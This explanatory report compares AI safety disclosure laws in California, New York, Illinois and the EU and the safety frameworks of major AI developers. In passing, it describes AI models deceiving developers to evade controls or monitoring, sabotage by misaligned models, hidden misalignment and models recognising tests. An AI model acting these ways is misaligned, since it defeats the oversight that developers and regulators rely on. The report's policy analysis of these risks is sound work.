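# Mandatory and voluntary safety disclosure by frontier AI developers: safety frameworks and model scorecards

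## What are safety frameworks and model scorecards?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish two kinds of safety document. A *safety framework* sets out how a developer will find, measure and limit severe risks across all its most advanced models. A *model scorecard* covers a single model and reports what the testers tried, what they found, what level of risk the company assigned and which protections it added. Developers published both voluntarily until 2025. Since then, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have required much of this disclosure by law.

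"Severe" has a fairly specific meaning here. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's statute, defines catastrophic risk to cover a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes biased answers and most everyday failures. The European rules cover the same core risks and add others, such as large-scale manipulation.

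### Frontier models

Both documents concern frontier models, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models (the same model can write code, translate and answer chemistry questions). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text of a pledge by sixteen companies, defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is sensible but hard to write into a statute, because the threshold changes with every release.

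Legislators identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its top tier above 10^25, a tenth of California's threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and pledges. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models exceeded California's threshold and around fifteen fell between the two. Developers seldom publish how much computing power they used, so the count of three is probably low.

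Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and it is becoming outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed that the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of those rules, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 floating-point operations within a few years. California adds a test of company size, applying its heavier duties to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

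### How the two documents fit together

Most frameworks rest on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards or a stop once a model reaches them. A *safeguard* is any measure that reduces the chance or harm of misuse, theft or loss of control. Some safeguards govern use, such as filters on what people can ask or limits on who gets access. Others protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the pairing of threshold and response an "if-then commitment".

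In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. The thresholds usually covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate-level science background make and use a weapon of mass destruction.

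For example, a hypothetical developer called Alder states in its framework that a model crosses the cyber threshold if it can take over a simulated company network, unaided, in at least half of its attempts. Alder promises to release any model that crosses the threshold only with filters that block requests for help with attacks, and to let very few staff access the weights. A year later, Alder trains a new model that takes over the network in seven of ten test attempts. The model's scorecard reports this result, states that the model has crossed the framework's threshold, and describes the filters, including how often testers got round them.

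People outside Alder need both documents to check how close the model came to the threshold. The scorecard reports the model's score, seven out of ten, and the framework sets out the threshold and what Alder has said it will do if a model reaches it.

The test is the weak point, because its result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, an effort called *elicitation*. If they had given the same model less time and no hacking tools, it might have succeeded three times out of ten, and Alder would not have had to add any filters. A test result therefore means little to a reader who does not know how much elicitation was done. Real results are also less clear than Alder's. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

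The report on a single model has several names. Companies call it a system card or a model card, California calls it a transparency report, and the EU's rules call it a Model Report. In this report, "scorecard" covers all of these, but not the grades that outsiders give to companies, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Bengio and colleagues use "transparency report" differently, for a company's account of its risk management in general.

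### From model cards to the first laws

The scorecard is the older of the two documents, and it was first proposed to address a different problem. Researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no way of knowing this beforehand. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses and its measured performance, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Their two sample cards covered a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

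Scorecards later began to cover risks from weapons and loss of control, and one for a frontier model can now run to well over a hundred pages. California's statute still serves the older purpose by requiring every frontier developer to state a model's intended uses, its languages and any general restrictions on use, which is close to what a 2018 model card contained. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments.

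In July 2023 seven US companies made a set of promises to the White House. One, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, was to publicly report their systems' capabilities, limitations and areas of appropriate use. SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported that this promise covered all new significant public releases. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), reported that some of the promises called for outside oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

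In 2023, METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks, Anthropic published the first one in September, and OpenAI adopted its own before the end of the year. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company also pledged to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its own thresholds. However, the pledge allowed each company's approach to "evolve", so long as the company explained the change in public.

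California meanwhile considered a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

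Newsom then convened a group of experts to develop a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes California as the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. The law dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement but kept its focus on the largest models, which Newsom had given as a reason for the veto. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers might eventually need a further law.

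The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, slightly before California's law, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law similar to California's, and Illinois followed in 2026.

CSIS found that the most demanding US bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Legislators adopted a kind of document that the industry already had. California's legislators acknowledged this in their findings, where they described publishing frameworks as an industry best practice but said that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient.

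### Who decides what the document contains

The laws mainly changed who controls the document. In the Alder example, managers learn a week before launch that the model succeeded in seven of ten attempts. They would rather not pay for the filters, so they consider raising the threshold from five successes in ten to nine. What happens next depends on which of three arrangements Alder works under.

If the document is voluntary, Alder's managers can make the change that afternoon. If Alder signed the Seoul pledge, it owes the public an explanation, but no regulator or penalty backs the pledge. There is a reasonable case for this freedom, because the science of testing is young and a threshold from 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment, particularly when it comes just as a model is about to cross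 the threshold.

**California law requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.** Alder still picks its own threshold and can still move it, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and a materially false statement about whether it follows its framework breaks the law. The statute sets no test for whether nine in ten is a sensible threshold. One worry is that a company bound by whatever it writes is safer with a vague framework than a precise one, so Alder's lawyers may well advise it to promise less.

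The EU's Code of Practice is the nearest example of a document whose content government sets. It is an imperfect example because independent experts drafted it, the Commission then endorsed it, and signing is optional. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with binding duties. A company that does not sign must show compliance some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

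The Code dictates much of what goes into a framework. Alder would need measurable tiers of risk, at least one of them higher than any its models had reached, and a safety margin in case its tests had missed something. It would also have to justify to the EU's AI Office why the risk was acceptable at nine in ten. Alder would propose that figure itself, because the Code leaves the numbers to the developer.

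### Who gets to read it

Whether a document binds a company is separate from whether the public can read it. In the Seoul pledge, companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also said they should share a fuller version with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

Under the EU's Code, developers give the AI Office their framework unredacted, and their Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. They publish just a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish the framework and the scorecard on their websites. A developer that redacts a passage, for example to protect a trade secret or public safety, must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Large developers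 also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are reports of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state.

So the European document is the more detailed of the two, but ordinary readers may see less of it. Under the Code, Alder would give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of what its model did in each relevant test. Nobody would want samples of successful break-ins made public. A regulator can read them safely if it has staff who understand them, but the experts who led the drafting were not confident that the AI Office would. They urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff. Public disclosure reaches many more readers, including academics and rival developers, but they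 see only what the company is willing to publish.

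## What do the laws in force require developers to disclose?

Only two of the four sets of rules are in force in December 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's heaviest duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the three state laws as built on "the same core regulatory template", which is California's.

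### California's SB 53

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. In the order of the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, they are:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards that fit the results of those tests;
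4. reviewing the results and the safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new scorecard;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
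9. setting up internal governance so that staff actually carry all this out;
10. managing the catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

The statute requires a company to describe its approach to each of these items but sets no minimum for any of them. A company that wrote that it hires outside testers when it sees a need would probably satisfy item 5. Item 6 affects when a developer must publish a scorecard, because that duty applies to new models and to "substantially modified" ones, and the developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. A company that frequently updates its models therefore has a lot of discretion over which updates require a scorecard.

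The scorecard, or transparency report, is due before or at the moment of deployment. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must give seven pieces of information:

- its website;
- a way for a person to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on its use.

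Most of these disclosures are ordinary product information, and hardly any concern danger. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A developer may include all of this information in a longer system card.

A summary can be very short. Alder, the hypothetical developer whose model took over a simulated network in seven of ten attempts, could probably write that the model had crossed the cyber threshold and that the company had added filters. It could leave out the score, the number of attempts and the tools the testers used.

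California requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly for testing doesn't count. A model that a company uses only in-house, for instance to write its own code, therefore needs no report, however capable it is. The statute partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer picks.

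A developer may redact text to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified. California also forbids all frontier developers, large or not, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

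#### Incidents

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to the model weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
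- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or hurt;
- a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow. On the wording of the first item, the theft of a leading model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, would not be reportable unless someone was hurt as a result. Only the item on deception can apply before any harm has occurred. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports. From January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated annual report on incidents.

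#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. It also may not punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists.

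Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation. They must share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. If a case reaches court and the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way even if the employee had not spoken up. An engineer outside the safety staff is not a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law still protects people who report violations.

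California does not require an audit, so a report from an insider is probably the state's best chance of learning that a company's practice no longer matches its published framework.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a renegotiated version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The second version repealed the first and replaced it with a close copy of California's law. Some summaries still describe the old text. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York a $100 million test for computing costs and a 100-person threshold for catastrophe. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has neither and uses California's figures throughout.

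The New York and California laws still differ on frameworks and incident reporting. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. How much more detail that means will depend on the regulator and the courts. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company can't wait until its own investigation is finished.

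New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office, naming its owners and contact persons, and pay a share of the office's costs. The developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. I think the office's power to make rules is the most important change, since it can consider requiring further reporting or publication without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. It may designate federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for the state's, but it can't add to what developers publish. New York's act, however, has no whistleblower section.

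Illinois passed its law with little opposition, including a House vote of 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *IL SB0315*. The law's main addition is an annual independent audit, which no other state requires. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

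The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor does not have to check the incident-reporting deadlines or the whistleblower rules, because they are in other sections. The act also does not direct the auditor to judge whether a threshold is sensible. If Alder raised its cyber threshold to nine successes in ten, published the change with a justification and followed the new version, an auditor could find it fully compliant.

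The other differences from California are small. Illinois has New York's 72-hour deadline and a similar disclosure statement, renewed every year. The risk summaries in a scorecard must be machine-readable, which should help researchers compare many models. The duty to publish scorecards has no delayed start, so from January 2027 large developers must publish summaries of assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028. This hardly matters in practice, because California already requires the framework.

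### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is binding law. According to the online article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The act leaves the detail to the Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in 40 pages what a company commits to do when it signs the Safety and Security chapter.

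#### Which models and which risks

The act's term for these models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

The EU act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is covered, but a model below that threshold can still come under the rules if its impact matches that of the leading models. California's law excludes any model below its threshold of 10^26 operations, however dangerous. Unlike California, the EU has no revenue test, though the Code allows small and medium-sized companies to give less detail.

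Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

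None of the four risks depends on a number of deaths or a sum of money. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples range from public mental health to animal welfare.

The European Union and California define cyber risk differently. Suppose a criminal uses Alder's model to find weaknesses in hospital networks across a country and write the attack code, but directs every step. The European definition covers this because it includes lowering the barriers for malicious people. California's covers cyberattacks only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its clause on expert help covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Read literally, SB 53 doesn't require a framework to address AI that helps human hackers, even though that is one of the more obvious dangers. Companies' own frameworks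 usually have a cyber threshold anyway.

#### The Framework

The Code's Framework must cover many of the same topics as California's, but the Code specifies more of the content. The Framework must describe measurable risk tiers and the safeguards each would require, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also state who in the company is responsible for each risk, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead.

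On security, for example, California requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. The Code requires them to set a goal that names the attackers their protections should stop. These attackers must include insiders and an outside group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

Signatories must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months and record any failure to follow it. They also commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withhold or withdraw it as necessary. No state law contains such a rule. The company makes the determination itself, which weakens the rule, but it must defend its reasoning to the AI Office.

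#### The Model Report

That defence goes into the Model Report, which is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also contain all test results relevant to the systemic risks, along with how the testers ran and scored each test and how they elicited the model's abilities. Their elicitation must be at least as effective as what the relevant misusers could manage. If criminals would give Alder's model hacking tools and many attempts, Alder's testers must do so too.

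The report also describes the safeguards and their limits, how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and the model's intended behaviour, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything). A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with the justification. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines the original justification.

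A company gives the AI Office its Framework within five business days of approving it internally. Its public summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken a safeguard. The company does not have to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

#### Outside evaluators and incidents

Under the Code, independent external evaluators must test a model before release, in addition to the company's own staff. External testing is not required if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process, or if the company searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on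 the company financially, operationally or in its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of such evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow rules such as not threatening anyone with the results, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These evaluators test the model, while an Illinois auditor checks the company's conduct, and neither regime requires both kinds of review.

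The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt, so the company must report it to the EU within five days. California would not require it to report a theft that hurt no one. The company must follow up every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

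#### Companies that have not signed

Companies must meet the four duties even if they choose not to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must report the measures it has taken to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

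In practice, non-signatories are still measured against the Code, and they have more paperwork. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code. This is an advantage, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. A signatory may also withdraw at any time.

#### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The independent evaluations it commissions can include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and can fine a company just for refusing a request for information,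 as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reported. Losing access to the EU market could harm a company with many European customers far more than a fine.

Older models have longer to comply. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the rules become enforceable in 2027 for models that were already on the market.

### The four regimes compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
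|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
| **Which risks** | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or loss of control | Same | Same | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the provider identifies |
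| **Framework** | Large developers publish it; ten matters; yearly review | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if necessary |
| **Scorecard** | Public; basic facts from all, risk summaries from large developers | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Full Model Report to the AI Office; public summary if necessary |
| **Incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
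| **Audit** | None | None | Annual, independent, from 2028 | No compliance audit; external evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What a breach can cost

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which can reach $1 million depending on how serious the violation is. The penalty applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the act, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. New York and Illinois copied this feature.

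The smallest company that counts as large has revenue of just over $500 million, and for that company the maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue:

$$\frac{\$1\text{ million}}{\$500\text{ million}} = 0.2\%$$

The cap is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of revenue as the company grows. If Alder has annual revenue of $10 billion, the $1 million cap is 0.01 per cent of that, or about 53 minutes of revenue.

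The AI Act's maximum fine depends on the company's turnover. Article 101, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces it, allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which follows the text as amended up to July 2026, gives the same 3 per cent. The 3 per cent limit is the higher of the two for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alder, with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

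| Annual revenue (dollars or euros) | California, one violation | New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | EU maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | €15 million (3%) |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.03% | €300 million (3%) |
| 100 billion | 0.001% | 0.003% | €3 billion (3%) |

If a dollar is treated as equal to a euro, Alder would have to commit 300 violations in California or 101 in New York, each fined at the maximum, to owe as much as one maximum EU fine. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, and if a court counted each day a document was missing as a separate violation, the total would be much larger. One false statement in a scorecard could break all three state laws, but for a first offence Alder would owe at most $3 million in total.

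These are maximum penalties, and a regulator may well settle for less. Even the state maximums could do little by themselves to deter a large company. If the filters on Alder's model cost it $20 million a year in lost sales, paying California's maximum for breaking its framework once would be much cheaper than keeping the filters it promised. The state laws therefore rely heavily on other pressures, such as bad publicity, employees who speak up, and customers or investors who read the documents. The EU's maximum would change that calculation if Alder expected the Commission to impose it.

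## What do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise in their own frameworks?

California leaves most of a framework's content to the company, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) largely decide for themselves what to promise. As of December 2026, Anthropic's current version is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, according to a page last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's newest version appears to be 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's still appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025, although the company announced a rewrite in August 2026.

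All three companies use capability thresholds, but they promise different responses when a model reaches one. OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches its highest threshold. Anthropic mainly promises to explain its decisions publicly, in more detail than any US law requires.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops developing models while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

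Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists both for each threshold. The industry column contains the demanding standards, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own promises are in the company column and are often much weaker.

#### Thresholds and responses

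There are four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** The model can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapons in question could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.
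- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model can replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields such as weapons, energy or AI. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

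This list does not include cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, which includes threats to human existence, and addresses California's definition in separate compliance documents.

For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve the protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security for the model's weights. For new weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use, and it promises to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

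The standard in the industry column is considerably higher at that second level. Under that standard, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the weights, which would probably mean "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level Anthropic does not promise to reach. RAND, a US research institute, grades security from 1 to 5, and level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers.

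In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard must stop. It argued that the weapons threat depended on many people using an unguarded model, and that a successful jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee.

#### Risk Reports

Anthropic's most substantive promise is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic has released, and any in-house model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. These in-house models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it poses these risks.

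A report must give the evidence, describe the safeguards and say whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, examines the released model Mythos 5 and another that it calls only "Model 2". It breaks the case for safety into numbered claims, such as that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It then lists ways the case could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers can dispute specific claims like these more easily than a bare statement that a model is safe.

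However, the reports bind Anthropic only loosely. When a report describes a safeguard, the company promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It could therefore weaken a safeguard and disclose this in the next report, though it says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes of this kind don't significantly increase the risk.

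#### Decisions, outside review and pauses

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The decision needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only when it rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

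Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also demand a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements.

Anthropic has sought such reviews voluntarily. In its February 2026 report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A review can find the argument weak without showing that the model is dangerous, and the policy does not require the company to stop in either case.

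Anthropic also promises that a third party will check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company has also begun giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Version 3.4 of the policy does not include this access, though Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to formalise such steps over time.

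The policy commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither applies if even one careless competitor is near the frontier. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances but does not commit to doing so.

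#### Goals and revisions

Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds at least as many jailbreaks as the hundreds of people in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, based on its own comparison. In the October roadmap, Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

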